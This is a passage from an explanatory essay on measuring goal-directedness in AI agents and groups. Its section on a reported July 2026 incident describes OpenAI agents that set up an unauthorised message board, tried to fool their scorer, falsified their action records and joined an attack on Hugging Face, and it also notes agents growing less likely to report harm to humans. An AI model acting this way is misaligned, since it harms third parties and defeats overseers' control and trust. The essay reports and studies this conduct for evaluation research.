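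To estimate R*, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. The researchers first asked the model only to measure a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks it would choose if it measured equally well during the full task.

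Another task was to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Its parts correspond closely to Arbital's four conditions. The researchers tested whether a model could predict the heights of the towers in an arrangement, pick the best arrangement, think of possible arrangements and, in a harder version, build the one it had chosen. A low score on the whole task suggests that the model has the abilities the conditions require but does not fully use them.

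Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers.

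The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability.

A model with a low score may still choose by consequences. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing a different outcome from the one in its instructions. The method also assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model makes little effort even when it only has to measure a block, R* is too low and its score too high. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* doubts that any such measure is objective, but accepts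 that testing ability first might help when the agent could not have affected the result.

Current models are far more capable than these eight, so the scores are out of date. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of ability with changes to the agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected it. The paper also uses probes to look for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, before and after the model reasoned in words.

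### Coordination that no single member explains

Everitt and colleagues' score applies to one agent at a time. Riedl's guessing game tests whether a group's behaviour contains something that its members' separate behaviour does not. In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size and could not see one another's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

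Agents that all reason alike can get stuck. Suppose the guesses of ten agents must add up to 183. If they all guess 18, the total is too low at 180, and if they all guess 19, it is too high at 190. They can succeed only if their guesses differ, for example if seven guess 18 and three guess 19.

Riedl's test uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One version of the test calculates

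S = I(group now; group next) − Σ I(member now; group next)

where "group" stands for the gap between the group's total and the target, and the sum covers all members. A positive S indicates synergy, which is information that the members provide together but not separately.

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 independently at random, and the group's state is whether their choices match. If a matching pair always matches in the next round and a mismatched pair never does, the group's present state predicts its next state perfectly, giving 1 bit of information. Neither agent's choice alone predicts the group's next state, so S is 1 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both agents start with the same random choice of 0 or 1 and keep repeating it, and the group's state is that number. Each agent's choice alone provides the full bit, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. A group can therefore coordinate perfectly and still get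 a negative score, because its members all provide the same information.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules and some advice on guessing. The second added a persona, such as an engineer who loves classical music. The third added both a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and adjust guesses to complement the group.

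Average synergy was above the level expected by chance under each of the three instructions. But on the test above, only about 3.5% of individual groups reached the 5% significance level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling the groups and does not identify which groups had synergy.

The instructions changed how the agents coordinated. Agents differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and even more consistently when they also had to think about others. The guesses of three agents together clearly predicted the group's next error only with the last instruction, and even then the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to those of the best pair. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three instructions. Groups with both synergy and overlapping information succeeded more often, but Riedl notes that these properties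 develop alongside good performance, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

Three other large models gave similar results, although one of them, Qwen3, sometimes reasoned endlessly about what to guess. A much smaller model mostly kept alternating between too high and too low.

These results do not show that a group had a goal of its own. Every agent had already read the group's goal in its instructions, and the last instruction told agents to complement one another. Synergy is also a statistical relationship that does not measure which outcomes a group prefers, so a group that worked together to miss the target could have just as much of it. The two robots that always go Left and two planners that always go Right would all score 0 for synergy, because their behaviour never varies.

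*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's experiments to argue that researchers should run tests like these before they call a team more than the sum of its parts. This is sensible, but a test for a group goal also needs an intervention. An experimenter could change the hidden target halfway through a game and see whether the group's total moves towards the new one. This would be a step towards the comparison with a single rational agent that Jørgensen and colleagues propose.

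### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents began working together, although nobody had given them a common task and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. OpenAI was testing each agent on its own task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. The fullest independent account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI.

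About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they could produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not implemented that check, yet the agents spent days trying to get around it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

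This is fairly good evidence that the agents made predictions and acted on them. An agent that simply submitted any correct answer would have passed, but these agents held back because of a false expectation about what would happen.

It is less clear whose success the agents wanted. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to get information for the others. But the agents who recruited them often looked for ones with little of their budget left, or told them that they could no longer score. Those agents had little to lose by helping, so their help does not show that they would have made a real sacrifice. They also had little to gain, which suggests that something besides their own score motivated them. METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. They may have valued the group's success, or they may have followed a habit, since one researcher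 told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

The group had some organisation. One agent sent out about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. The agents developed signals for claiming shared equipment and for telling others to stop, though they still sometimes came into conflict. When the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising, hundreds of agents left other projects to join it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. According to METR, the group reached several results that a single agent probably could not have, but it never found a general way to fool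 the scorer during the period METR studied.

| Condition | A single agent | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts outcomes | Good evidence, because agents acted on what they expected the scorer to do | Agents shared their predictions, and many acted on the same ones |
| Ranks outcomes | Agents preferred results that would earn a pass, but it is unclear whose pass mattered to them | Most work went into methods that would help many agents |
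| Searches for options | Agents proposed and tested ways to pass | Agents explored several approaches in parallel |
| Acts on what it finds | Agents followed up promising ideas, including other agents' ideas | Hundreds of agents moved to the most promising approach, though coordination sometimes failed |

The evidence is stronger for the individual agents than for the group. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, so hundreds of them may have acted together because each responded in the same way to the same messages. Their behaviour would also fit a loosely organised group agent. Nobody changed the group's circumstances to see whether its priorities would change as a single agent's would, so we can't tell from observation alone which explanation is right.

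### Whether stated reasoning is good evidence

Much of what METR concluded about the agents' aims comes from their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. There are three reasons to take these chains of thought seriously. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. OpenAI also tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to make them look good. Finally, the agents' stated belief about the scorer explains why they did not just submit the correct answers, which would otherwise be strange.

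A model can still fail to act on its stated reasoning. In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, which was the better plan, and then continued without taking them.

METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model also involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. METR warns that the summarising agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had falsified, though every case METR found was a small test.

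An experiment would provide better evidence than the reasoning alone. A researcher could tell new copies of the model that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the stated reason was the real one, the copies should submit the answer and stop looking for ways around the check. METR could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

### What to test at each level

To test a single agent, an evaluator can:

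- change the team's objective in its instructions while keeping its role the same, and then do the reverse;
- compare how well it does each part of a task alone and as part of the whole;
- replay recorded messages from teammates and change one request at a time, to see which requests it follows and how much of its own success it gives up.

To test the group, the evaluator can:

- change the objective and check whether the team's joint behaviour changes as a single agent's would;
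- block or delay messages and see what the team can still do;
- replace some members with agents from other training runs or based on other models;
- vary the number of agents;
- record what the team as a whole fails to do, such as telling a human about a problem.

Zarov and colleagues' safety tests show why the last item matters. They tested their model in three scenarios, involving a takeover, a cyberattack and a falsified safety report. At every stage of training, agents almost always refused to take part in the harm. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, they became less likely to report it to humans as training went on. A test that checked only whether each agent refused would have missed this decline. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this.

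Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in tests of single agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting up an unauthorised message board. An evaluator who tests 100 agents separately has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them do it. If 1,200 agents run at once and act independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. Among the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, it would be almost certain. One agent set up the main board in the Hugging Face incident, and hundreds of others only had to find it and join. An agent tested alone has no board to find, so evaluators cannot learn from the test whether it would join one.
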